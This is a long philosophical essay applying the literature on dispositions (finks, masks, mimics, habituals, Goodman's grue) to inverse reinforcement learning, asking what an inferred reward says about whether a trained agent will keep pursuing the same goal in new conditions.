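A thing can have a disposition without behaving accordingly, and it can also behave that way without having the disposition. The simple conditional analysis rules out both cases, because it holds that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if something struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the supporters of this analysis. If they were right, an agent disposed to go to the coin when it lies at the left end would go there whenever somebody put the coin there, and a single failure would prove that the agent lacked the disposition.

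### Finks, masks and mimics

The philosopher C. B. Martin thought of the first counterexamples in 1957 but didn't publish them until 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a device, the "electro-fink", that makes a live wire dead as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire is live while nothing touches it, but it would not conduct if a conductor touched it. The device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live on contact, so the wire would conduct if touched even though it isn't live now. A fink is anything that removes or supplies a disposition when the trigger occurs. George Molnar pointed out that fuses are real devices of this kind.

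In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) considers an objection about timing. If the wire takes a moment to go dead, it will conduct for that moment, so the conditional is true after all. If it goes dead instantly, the example is too strange for anyone to trust their intuitions about it. Lewis replies that many dispositions take time to produce their effects. A circuit breaker only has to act before enough current has flowed to electrocute somebody. In his own example, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and will cast a spell to toughen it the moment anything strikes it, before the cracks can spread.

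A mask prevents the behaviour but leaves the disposition in place. In Mark Johnston's example, a fragile glass survives a fall because it is in protective packing, though the packing hasn't changed the glass. Alexander Bird's example is a poison whose victim has taken the antidote. The difference between finks and masks can be subtle. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, describes an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin. If he takes a fast-acting drug at the first provocation, he stops being irascible for a while, so the drug is a fink. If he bites his tongue, he is still irascible and only masks it. Fara (2005), in *Dispositions and habituals*, points out that masks are very common. Wood doesn't burn when someone heats it in a vacuum chamber, and lacquered pastries don't go bad in a baker's window.

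A mimic produces the behaviour without the disposition. In a story that Lewis credits to Daniel Nolan, a man who hates styrofoam hears the distinctive sound a styrofoam dish makes when struck, and comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but it is hardly fragile. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, give another example, an iron pot attached to a grenade with a sensitive detonator.

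### Lewis's repair

Lewis tries to save the link with conditionals by adding the property that does the causal work. On his analysis, x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if

x has an intrinsic property B at t such that, for some later time t′, if s occurred at t and x kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of x's giving r.

An intrinsic property of x is one that an exact copy of x would share, whatever its surroundings. A cause is x-complete if it includes every property of x that the effect depends on, though it may omit things outside x. The sorcerer's glass is fragile because its molecular structure would make it break if it kept that structure for long enough after the blow, even though the sorcerer would never let it keep the structure that long.

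The word "intrinsic" matters because of cases like that of Willie, a weak pacifist whose very big brother protects him. Anyone who bothers Willie will regret it, but Lewis says the disposition responsible belongs to the brother. Lewis also holds only the property B fixed, not everything about the glass. If the glass's whole inner state had to stay the same, the blow couldn't bend it or start a crack, so the glass would never break.

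The analysis deals with finks but not with masks, since the packed glass keeps its structure throughout the fall and still doesn't break. Lewis prefers to write the exception into the trigger, so that a poison is something disposed to kill people who take it without its antidote. He suspects that the choice between this description and talk of masking is only book-keeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a tension in this approach. An unpacked copy of the glass is disposed to break when struck. If the packed glass is not, then the packing material has changed the glass's dispositions from outside, which contradicts the assumption Lewis used against the simple analysis.

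Lewis's analysis handles some mimics better than others. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* describes a gold chalice that a watchful angel would shatter if anyone dropped it. No property of the chalice would help to cause this, so the analysis correctly implies that the chalice isn't disposed to shatter. The current version describes a styrofoam dish whose structure makes a sound when the dish is struck, which brings a man who tears it apart. It concludes that the analysis wrongly counts the dish as disposed to break. Lewis could reply that fragile things have to break by a direct and standard process, but he doesn't think all dispositions work this way. HIV kills by letting other infections in, and people still call it a lethal virus. We therefore have to specify, for each disposition, how the result must come about.

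Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis instead. They say the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, but not disposed to break when struck. The drawback is that dispositions then depend on the surroundings. An agent, for example, would stop being disposed to go to the coin whenever somebody shut a door in front of it.

On David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's account, a thing is disposed to do B in C if it would do B in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C, so the behaviour need not always follow. This account suits trained agents, because researchers already report how often an agent succeeds over many test environments. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that it is very hard to say what the proportions are when there are infinitely many cases and some matter more than others. Researchers avoid this problem by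 choosing a test set, but an agent that succeeds in 90% of one set may succeed in 10% of another.

### "Other things being equal"

Fara replaces the conditional with a habitual statement, such as "John walks to school", which is true even if John takes the bus in a storm. According to the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fara holds that an object is disposed to do B in conditions C if it has an intrinsic property in virtue of which it habitually does B in C. Likewise, a poison kills people who swallow it, even if an antidote occasionally saves one.

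But which exceptions can a habit tolerate? Fara counts a habitual statement as true if every exception to it is permissible. Yli-Vakkuri (2010), in *Conditional and Habitual Analyses of Disposition Ascriptions*, shows that this brings the conditional back. These two statements are logically equivalent:

- Every case in which C occurs without B is a permissible exception.
- In every case that is not a permissible exception, if C occurs, then B does.

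The second is a conditional with an "other things being equal" clause, but it doesn't specify which things have to be equal. Taking habits as basic and leaving out the permissible exceptions doesn't help. Suppose Mary is disposed to smoke when she gets home, but her roommates take away her cigarettes every time. Yli-Vakkuri points out that "Mary smokes when she gets home" is then false, although she still has the disposition.

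Martin had already objected to clauses of this kind. The cases they exclude seem to have nothing in common except that the object has the disposition while the conditional is false, or lacks it while the conditional is true. "Other things being equal, it would break" may then mean only "it would break unless it didn't", which is true of everything. We can't give the clause more content without already knowing what the disposition is.

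The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing there is beer in the fridge is nothing more than having a set of dispositions, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer, saying yes if somebody asks, and feeling surprised to find none. Each disposition holds only other things being equal, and he uses this condition to answer the objection that people might hide a mental state perfectly. He argues that sugar would still be soluble on a planet whose inhabitants guarded their one patch of water so well that sugar never dissolved in it.

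According to Schwitzgebel, someone may set aside a class of exceptions if the resulting error doesn't matter for their purpose, or if they explicitly mark those cases as abnormal. This explains how people manage with such clauses in everyday life, but it also means that two observers with different purposes can disagree about whether the same failure refutes the same claim. His account does let them consider other evidence, such as whether a person who never goes to the fridge would be surprised to learn that it is empty.

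### Three agents that walk away from the coin

None of these philosophers was discussing trained policies, so applying their cases to the agent in the corridor goes beyond their claims. Suppose researchers have recorded three agents in corridors with the coin at the right end, and all three always reached it. Somebody then moves the coin to the left end, and all three still go right.

The first agent has a faulty camera that shows the coin on the right. Its corrupted observations mask its goal, and it would go left if someone repaired the camera. If preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, as Guala holds, the agent may even be acting on its preference.

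The second agent starts towards the coin but is still learning. The floor at the left end is rough, and the agent's training algorithm penalises steps on rough ground. After two such steps, the algorithm has changed the agent's weights so much that it no longer responds to coins, and it turns round. The learning is a fink because the new condition triggered it and it removed the goal. If the agent had collected the coin a dozen times before it stopped responding to coins, the learning would not be a fink, because the disposition would have shown itself first. Freezing the weights rules out this kind of fink, but the contents of the agent's memory could still change.

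The third agent always steps right, so it looked like it was pursuing the coin as long as the coin was on the right.

| Agent | Was it disposed to pursue the coin before the move? | Is it disposed to now? | What would make it go left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty camera | Yes | Yes | Repairing the camera |
| Further learning | Yes | No | Restoring the old weights and freezing them |
| Fixed habit | No | No | Neither of these |

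The first failure is one of manifestation, the second of persistence and the third of existence.

Unlike the angel and the man who hates styrofoam, the habit is inside the agent. In the original corridor, the agent's wiring and starting position cause it to reach the coin, so Lewis's analysis implies that it is disposed to reach coins at the right end. The agent does have that disposition, but nobody means that by wanting the coin. To exclude the habit, the disposition the researcher ascribes has to cover corridors with the coin in other places. Many philosophers think that ordinary dispositions also have several triggers, and that a fragile thing may break when twisted or shaken as well as when struck.

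The researcher must also say what the agent consists of. Handfield and Bird describe a uranium pile with a fail-safe mechanism that drops moderating rods into it when radiation rises. The uranium by itself is disposed to melt down, but the uranium, rods and mechanism together are not. Similarly, the first agent's neural network may be disposed to pursue the coin wherever it is, while the network and the broken camera together are not. A researcher who watches the whole robot and then makes a claim about the network is describing a different object from the one observed.

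Even if an inferred reward did entail that the agent is disposed to pursue it, that disposition would not guarantee that the agent pursues it in every condition. Anyone who cites the reward as a guarantee of behaviour has to say which conditions the guarantee covers and which failures they will excuse.

### A mistake or a different goal

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a problem in 1982 that makes excuses hard to judge. Suppose two people, Don and Van, have only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, Don would answer 125 and Van would answer 5, because what Van means by "plus" matches addition only for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Their different dispositions are not enough to show that they follow different rules, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. Saul, another character in Handfield and Bird's discussion, adds 189 and 277, forgets to carry and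 gets 456 instead of 466. If his rule were whatever he is disposed to do, 456 would be correct by his rule, and nobody would ever make a mistake.

The same problem arises for rewards. Suppose an agent goes to any coin up to 57 cells away and always turns back if the coin is further off. Everything it does fits the description that it is pursuing the coin and failing at long distances, but also the description that it is succeeding at something else, such as getting nearby coins and otherwise returning to where it started.

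Martin and John Heil replied to Kripke that Saul has the disposition to add correctly, but finks or masks sometimes interfere with it. Handfield and Bird accept this reply when a loud noise distracts Saul, but not when the interference comes from a lasting feature of Saul himself. They compare two milk drinkers. Joon's body doesn't produce lactase, the enzyme that breaks down lactose, so he mixes some into his milk. He is still lactose intolerant, and the added enzyme is an antidote. Jim isn't lactose intolerant, because his body makes its own lactase, and nobody would call that lactase a permanent antidote to an intolerance.

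Fara thinks that a temporary internal mask can leave a disposition in place. If lemons give someone a stomach ache, drinking a glass of milk first may prevent the ache without removing the disposition. Handfield and Bird are unsure about this but allow for it, so they claim only that a thing lacks a disposition if it has a relatively permanent, intrinsic fink or mask to that disposition.

By this test, an agent that turns back because fog hides the coin is making a mistake, but one that turns back because its memory never covers more than 57 cells is not disposed to go to more distant coins. This seems too strict a test of goals. Nobody lives long enough to add two sufficiently large numbers, but most people would still say that they know how to add and are limited by their memory and lifespan.

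One could reply that the goal belongs to a part of the agent. A pocket calculator with a ten-digit display can't show longer sums, but its processor may carry out the rule for addition perfectly. Handfield and Bird answer that adding long numbers column by column probably needs memory as well, so the processor alone may not be disposed to add them. They also ask why the processor should determine what the calculator is doing, when the processor and memory together have a different disposition. They call this the privileging problem, and suggest that an account of what a part evolved to do might help solve it.

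Researchers use IRL because they don't want to assume that an agent's goal is its training reward. Defining the goal as whatever training selected the agent for, with training as the counterpart of evolution, would make that assumption true by definition. An agent that always steps right would then count as wanting the coin and making a mistake whenever the coin is on the left.

IRL usually relies on its behaviour model, a theory of what mistakes look like, to decide whether behaviour reflects a goal or a lack of ability. If the Boltzmann agent with β = 10 and γ = 0.9 starts in the middle of a very long corridor, with the coin 58 steps to the right, a step right is worth 0.9⁵⁷, or about 0.0025, and a step left about 0.0020. The agent should therefore step right with probability 0.501, and the chance that its first twenty steps all go left is less than one in a million. A researcher who sees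 twenty steps left will reject the reward for the coin and infer another one. If the cause is limited memory, the researcher has mistaken a lack of ability for a goal, because the Boltzmann model does not account for limited memory.

An experiment could provide better evidence than the model. If the agent goes to distant coins as soon as its memory is enlarged, the memory limit explains why it used to turn back. If it still turns back, a reward for nearby coins becomes more plausible. Researchers who test trained agents in new environments must also work out whether an agent has lost competence or is competently pursuing something else.

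### Deciding in advance what to excuse

Bird gives two reasons why writing every possible interference into a claim about a disposition doesn't work for poisons. First, nobody can list all the antidotes without knowing in detail how each poison works. Second, a complete list would exclude too much. Dimercaprol, for example, is an antidote to arsenic but not to snake venom. If a man who has taken dimercaprol dies of a cobra bite, a disposition to kill people who have taken no antidote to any poison doesn't explain his death, because he had taken one.

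Any list of interferences a researcher can write will therefore be incomplete. She may wrongly reject a goal because of an interference she didn't foresee, but she can correct that error later. If she leaves the list open, no behaviour could show that she is wrong about the goal.

Suppose a researcher claims that an agent pursues the coin and announces beforehand that she will exclude only trials with a camera fault, which a separate sensor records. She tests the agent in 100 corridors with the coin on the left, and it reaches the coin in 60. The camera was faulty in 20 of the corridors, and the agent reached the coin in 10 of those. She has to drop all 20, including the successes, which leaves 50 successes in 80 trials, or 62.5%. If she dropped only the 10 failures, she would get 60 out of 90, or 67%, which would inflate her result. Either way, 30 failures count against her claim, and whether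 it holds depends on the success rate she predicted.

If she leaves the list open, she can say that something must have interfered in those 30 corridors too, and she could say the same if the agent had never reached the coin. Her claim would then fit any result, as does the trivial reward function that rewards an agent for whatever it does.

She may still learn from the failures. If she finds that the agent turned back wherever the floor was wet, she can add wet floors to the list of excuses, provided she then tests the longer list in corridors she hasn't used before. She also has to be able to detect an excuse without checking whether the agent reached the coin. She can do this with a wet floor, but she can count confusion as an excuse only if she has some sign of it other than the agent's failure.

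Each excuse also makes the guarantee less useful. Someone who buys the agent for a dusty warehouse where cameras often fail may find that it leaves most of the coins uncollected, even though the researcher's claim is still true.

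## What it takes to carry an inferred reward to a new condition

A researcher can list all her excuses in advance and still have no reason to expect the agent to pursue the same reward in the warehouse. The usual argument is that rewards generally carry over to new conditions better than policies do, a claim that *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits to Stuart Russell. A small change in the environment, such as in how often actions go wrong, can make a learned policy useless, and there may be no simple way to repair it. The reward still applies because it doesn't depend on the dynamics. If the environment gains new states, the researcher has to extend the reward to cover them, but she might have to discard the policy.

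A reward can also be much shorter than a policy. "One point for the coin" describes the goal in a corridor of any length, while a policy needs an entry for every combination of cell and coin position. The strongest argument for the guarantee reading is that if an agent's behaviour in many conditions follows from one short reward, it seems natural to say that the agent is disposed to pursue that reward in all of them.

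### Training a new agent and predicting the old one

Suppose an agent always sends the command "right". A researcher watches it in the original corridor and infers a reward of 1 for reaching cell 5. Somebody then swaps the wires, so that "right" moves the agent left. A new agent trained on the inferred reward learns to send "left" and reaches cell 5, while the observed agent keeps sending "right" and ends up in cell 1. The inferred reward still works for training a new agent after the swap, but it wrongly predicts that the observed agent will reach cell 5.

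The survey lists successful applications of both kinds. In one, engineers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used the resulting reward to train a helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres. They only needed the reward to make the helicopter fly well, so it didn't matter whether the pilot would have had the same preferences in a storm. Other researchers inferred rewards to predict taxi drivers' routes, or to slip past a patrol after learning the patrollers' preferences and route. These applications depend on how the observed agents will behave in the future. If the patrollers' aims have changed since they were observed, the intruder may get caught.

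Economists mostly use inferred rewards to make predictions. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences under a high tax on new cars, then used them to simulate other tax rates. Denmark had taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data contained little evidence of what a lower tax would do. The study concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Their conclusion assumes that Danes would weigh price against comfort in the same way once cars were cheaper. If some people wanted a new car partly because the tax made it a luxury, their preferences would change with the tax.

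Russell's claim therefore supports using an inferred reward for training, provided the reward is the right one. To predict how the observed agent will behave in a new condition, a researcher also needs to assume that the agent pursues a reward at all, will pursue the same one in that condition, and will understand the condition well enough to do so.

### Choosing the environments

Finding the right reward is easier when the agent is observed in more than one environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the researcher set the environment's dynamics, observe the agent's policy, and then decide which dynamics to try next.

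Adding the same constant to the reward of every state, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change behaviour in any environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and don't try to remove it. They use the term experimental unidentifiability when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in those tried so far. The tie between "coin" and "right end" is an example.

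A researcher who can impose any dynamics can remove experimental unidentifiability almost completely. Amin and Singh's method starts by having the agent choose between pairs of states. In each state of a pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the other state, so an optimal agent reveals which state it prefers. One experiment can compare many pairs, and a knock-out tournament finds the best and worst states.

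In every other state, the researcher then lets the agent choose between staying there permanently and taking a gamble that moves it permanently to either the best state, with probability q, or the worst. If the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0, the agent accepts whenever q is higher than the value of its current state. For a state worth 0.3, it accepts at q = 1/2, refuses at 1/4 and accepts at 3/8, so the value must be between 0.25 and 0.375. Each further experiment halves the range for all the states at once. With a hundred states, 14 experiments for the tournaments and ten for the gambles would be enough to determine every reward to within a thousandth.

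The method assumes that the agent is optimal for one fixed reward in every environment. A constant reward fits any behaviour, as it does in a single environment. Amin and Singh therefore let the method give any answer if the true reward is constant, and comment that researchers usually study agents they believe to have some preference. So this method, too, assumes that the agent has a goal.

Observing the agent in several environments can at least test that assumption. An agent that always stays where it is would do so in both states of every pair, which is optimal only if the two states are equally good. After enough pairs, only constant rewards would fit its behaviour. A researcher who saw this would have good reason to doubt that the agent had a goal.

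Real experimenters have less freedom. They can add walls to a maze, but they can't make a step to the left land the agent at the far end. They can still learn a lot by adding walls. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, the agent always takes the shortest route to a cell x. It may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a cell y on the way. If new walls put x at least 11 steps away and y no more than four, and the agent settles for y, the researcher learns that y is worth something and roughly how much. Amin and Singh also simulated agents in 10 × 10 mazes where one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best estimates from a single maze were wrong by more than 5 in the worst cell.

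### What a second agent adds

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when two environments are enough if the researcher can't choose them. Their agents follow the maximum entropy model, and the researcher knows their complete policies. For a single agent, every reward that fits has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)v(s′),

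where λ is the weight of the entropy bonus, T gives the transition probabilities, the sum runs over the next states s′, and v can be any function of the state. This is potential shaping again, with one free number per state.

A second agent with the same reward but different dynamics, or a different discount factor, gives a second expression for the same r. Setting the two equal gives one equation for each combination of state and action, with two unknown numbers per state. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when

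rank [I − γ₁T¹ₐ, I − γ₂T²ₐ] = 2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states and the matrix stacks these blocks for every action a. The rank is the number of independent equations. It is one less than the number of unknowns because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour.

A second agent helps because shaping that cancels out for one agent usually doesn't for another. For example, one of the rewards that fitted the corridor at a discount factor of 0.89 would make an agent with a factor of 0.9 walk back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever. If a second agent with the same goal discounts at 0.9 and walks straight to the coin, the researcher can discard that reward.

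In 100 random tests with 18 states and five actions, Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 35 every time, as the condition requires. Each test gives 90 equations for 36 unknowns. Two policies from unrelated rewards would almost never satisfy all of them, so a solution is some evidence that the two agents shared a reward.

No number of agents is enough to determine the reward if the state includes something that actions can't affect. Anna, for example, can't affect the weather. Adding ten points to her reward for every wet day would change nothing she does, because she gets them whether she cycles or takes the bus. The extra points would matter only if she could choose between living in a wet city and a dry one.

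For many purposes, a researcher doesn't need to identify a unique reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with the observed agents will train an optimal agent in a new environment if and only if observing another agent there would not narrow down the reward further. They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent one extra step. The observations never identified a unique reward, but after four agents in different winds, a fifth did not narrow it down further, and the recovered reward produced an optimal policy in winds that none of the four had faced.

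That condition assumes that an agent in the new environment would have the same reward. Without that assumption, watching an agent there could still reveal a different goal. Rolland and colleagues also suggest that a single agent whose environment changes over time could replace several agents, as long as its reward stays fixed. Anyone who wants to predict that agent faces the question of persistence, which is whether its reward stays fixed.

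### When the record is finite

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the rank condition isn't enough when the researcher has only a finite number of demonstrations. In its example, an agent gets a reward of 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In the first environment, the agent moves to state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, plus a small amount b if the agent takes action 0 in state 0. The rank condition holds for any b above zero.

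With b = 0.01, the agent takes the better action in state 0 with probability 0.502, while an agent with the opposite reward takes the same action with probability 0.498. It would take tens of thousands of visits to state 0 to tell the two agents apart, so a researcher with less data could easily report the opposite of the true reward. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in state 1, a policy trained on that mistaken reward tends to leave.

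Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure the difference between two environments by the angles between the sets of reward changes that go undetected in each. They prove that a reward learned from two sufficiently different environments transfers to any dynamics, and that one learned from a single environment transfers to small changes in its dynamics. Both results again assume that all the observed agents share one reward, though the agents may be slightly suboptimal.

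Demonstrations are hard to collect, so it also matters which environments they come from. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose each new environment from a fixed list, seeking the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the expert acts optimally for it, with a known level of noise.

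They compared several methods on randomly generated problems with 20 states. Each method got 100 demonstrations, either from ten environments or from just one of them. They then trained policies on the inferred rewards in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss of return under the expert's true reward, multiplied by 100. In the first column, all ten environments differed from one another to a similar degree, and in the second, some were much more alike than others.

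| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IRL, choosing the most informative environment | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, taking the environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the bottom two rows, a reward inferred from one environment did worse in new ones than a plain copy of the expert's policy. This is a problem for Russell's claim, and it suggests that rewards transfer well only once the researcher has demonstrations from environments varied enough to identify them. Villin and colleagues also prove that some error can remain however many demonstrations the researcher collects from the environments on the list. This happens when the best behaviour in a new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals.

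In another test, with 100 random mazes, their method often chose mazes whose walls cut the expert off from all its goals. The expert then wandered evenly among the cells it could reach, which showed that none of them was worth more than another. So an agent's behaviour can be informative even when it cannot reach any goal.

Villin and colleagues describe their purpose as predicting how the expert would act in new circumstances, but they measure how well a newly trained policy performs under the expert's reward. The two coincide in their simulations only because they programmed the expert to be optimal for the same reward everywhere.

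### Moving the coin

What a researcher can learn by moving the coin depends on the same assumption. Suppose the coin is in cell 1 and the Boltzmann agent, with β = 10 and γ = 0.9, starts in cell 3. If the agent wants the right end, it steps right with probability 0.847, as before. If it wants the coin, the corridor is the mirror image of the original, so it steps right with probability 0.153. Each step right from cell 3 favours "right end" over "coin" by 0.847/0.153, or about 5.5 to 1, and ten such steps favour it by about 27 million to 1.

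A third candidate rewards reaching the coin when it is on the right and reaching the right end otherwise. This switching reward makes the same predictions as "right end" in both corridors, so observing more steps in them can't separate the two. But it implies that the agent was pursuing the coin until somebody moved it, whereas "right end" implies that the agent never cared about the coin. The test identifies the agent's goal only if the researcher assumes that the agent has one goal that doesn't switch.

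A further test could rule out this particular switch by putting the coin in cell 4, where collecting it doesn't end the episode. Under the switching reward, the agent has nothing more to gain once it has the coin, so it should step left or right with equal probability. An agent that wants the right end should then step right with probability 0.870, so each step right counts against the switching reward by 1.74 to 1. But this test wouldn't rule out any reward that switches at some other position, such as "the coin when it is in cell 2, otherwise the right end".

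In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a general version of this problem, which he called the "new riddle of induction". A thing is "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims give different predictions for emeralds first examined after that date.

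Whether a definition needs a switch depends on the vocabulary, which was Goodman's reply to the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition contains one. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would need a switch to define "green". The same is true of goals. If "target" means the coin when it is on the right and the right end otherwise, and "spare" means whichever of the two is not the target, then the switching reward is simply a reward for the target. The coin is now the goal that needs a switch, because it is the target when the coin is on the right and the spare otherwise.

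Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that people have used in many successful predictions. That is a good reason to expect future emeralds to be green, but a much weaker reason to expect an agent's goals never to switch. Thoma's coffee drinker has tea before important meetings, and her preferences don't seem contrived. Trained policies have a shorter record than people or emeralds. If the coin was always at the right end during training, nothing in training favoured a policy that pursues the coin everywhere over one that switches. A switch is also more likely at the change from training to a new condition than at an arbitrary future date.

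### An agent with a known goal

Knowing what an agent wants may not be enough to predict even one of its decisions in a new condition, because the observer doesn't know what the agent believes about that condition. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that this is true even if the observer knows that the agent will still want the same thing and will choose what it thinks best.

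They describe both the world and the agent's beliefs with structural causal models, in which a rule computes each variable from other variables and hidden background factors. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. The agent has its own model, M̂, and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under M̂. The utility Y lies between 0 and 1, and the observer's data include Y, the agent's decisions and the other variables.

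The agent's model may differ from the real world, but Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent is grounded. This means that for every decision d,

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V),

where V stands for all the variables, P̂_d for their probabilities after decision d in the agent's model, and P_d for the real ones. A grounded agent is right about what every decision leads to in the training environment, though it may be wrong about why.

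An agent is weakly predictable in a new condition if the observer can rule out at least one decision. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. To rule out a decision d′, the observer has to find another decision d that gives higher expected utility in every model that fits the data. Bellot and colleagues call this difference in expected utility the preference gap, and its lowest possible value across those models must be above zero.

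Their first theorem covers interventions that fix a set of variables Z at the values z. Let c be the context, meaning the information the agent has when it decides. For a decision d, write p for P_d(c, z), the probability that c and z occur together, m for the average utility in those cases, and u for 1 − P_d(z), the probability that Z differs from z. Let p′, m′ and u′ be the same quantities for another decision d′. The agent is weakly predictable if and only if there are decisions d and d′ for which

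mp / (p + u) − (m′p′ + u′) / (p′ + u′) > 0.

The first fraction is the lowest expected utility that d could have in the agent's model, and the second is the highest that d′ could have. Cases in the record where Z happened to equal z show what follows from z. The other cases, which have probability 1 − P(z), don't show how they would have turned out under z, so the observer must allow that they might all have gone badly under d and well under d′.

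If there is no context and Y is either 0 or 1, the condition becomes much simpler:

P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d′(z, Y = 0) − 1 > 0.

### Two treatments and a second drug

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but the types are hidden from view. Z is 1 or 0 depending on the patient's blood pressure, and Y is 1 if the patient does well:

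| Type | Z | Y on treatment 0 | Y on treatment 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Treatment 1 works for three types out of five and treatment 0 for two, so the AI prefers treatment 1. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4. The record contains no cases with Z = 1 for the other three types, so it doesn't constrain what the AI believes about how they will respond.

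In one model that fits all the observations, treatment 1 now works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%, so the AI will choose treatment 1. In another, treatment 0 works for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%, so it will choose treatment 0. The AI has the same goal in both models and would have behaved identically in training.

The record limits how far apart the models can be. Types 1 and 4 both do well on treatment 1, so it must work for at least 0.4 of the patients. Type 1 does badly on treatment 0, so that treatment can work for at most 0.8. The lowest possible preference gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, as in the second model. Treatment 0 might work only for type 4, while treatment 1 might work for everybody, so the lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 0 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both gaps are higher than the −1 they would be without any data, but they are still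 negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

The simple form of the condition also shows how restrictive the theorem is. The treatments in the example don't affect blood pressure, so P(z) is the same for both, and the two probabilities in the condition add up to at most 2P(z). So the observer can rule out a treatment only if more than half of the patients in the record already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. For a coin that was never on the left in training, P(z) is zero and the expression has its lowest possible value, −1.

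The bounds become tighter if the agent is also grounded in other environments, or if the observer knows something about which variables affect which. They become looser if the agent's beliefs about the training environment are only approximately right. If the AI knows that the rule for Z has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the record contains. Suppose instead that the AI will treat older patients, and both it and the observer know that 90% of them have Z = 1, compared with 40% in training. For patients with Z = 1, the calculated bounds are then −0.55 and −1, which still exclude neither treatment.

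All these results take as given the utility that IRL is supposed to find. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that an AI may have learned to pursue a substitute for Y, such as its own idea of a patient's health. If nothing is known about how the substitute relates to Y, the preference gap is unconstrained. If the substitute also indicates health in at least 90% of the cases where Y does, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82, slightly wider than when the goal is known.

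### What could support persistence

None of these theorems proves that an agent will pursue the same reward in a new condition. The theorems about several environments assume that the reward is the same in every environment, and Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI maximises the same utility before and after the change. Their conclusions therefore depend on persistence, as one would expect on the presupposition reading, so citing them as evidence for persistence would be circular.

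Some of the evidence that an inferred reward will hold in a new condition can come from the agent's behaviour in other environments. The researcher infers a reward from a few environments and tests its predictions in the rest. If one reward predicts the agent correctly in 50 environments drawn at random, she can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 6% of further environments drawn in the same way. But a customer's warehouse isn't a random draw from her test set. To extend the result to the warehouse, she has to judge that it resembles the tested environments in the respects that matter to the agent. Goodman's riddle is about how anyone could know which respects those are.

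Knowing how the agent was trained would help with that judgement. If the coin lay in many places during training, a policy that gave up on the coin in some of those places would have earned less reward, and training would have tended to correct this. That is a reason to expect the agent to keep pursuing the coin across the places used in training, but it gives little evidence about places outside that range.

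The researcher could also examine how the agent produces its actions. An agent whose network weights are frozen can still pursue the coin in one condition and the right end in another, so she would need to find the part of the network that registers where the coin is and check that it steers the agent in the same way wherever the coin lies. Guala expects such evidence about the causal basis of a disposition to improve predictions.

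Economists studying people can sometimes rely on evidence from other settings. Danish drivers' tastes, for example, may well change more slowly than tax rates, and researchers could check this against tax reforms in other countries. Nobody has comparable experience with most trained policies. The most direct evidence is a trial in the new condition. This leaves less to predict, but it can still be worthwhile if the agent will act there many times. Researchers have run such trials with agents trained on the video game CoinRun by moving the coin away from the end of the level.

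## What experiments with trained game agents show

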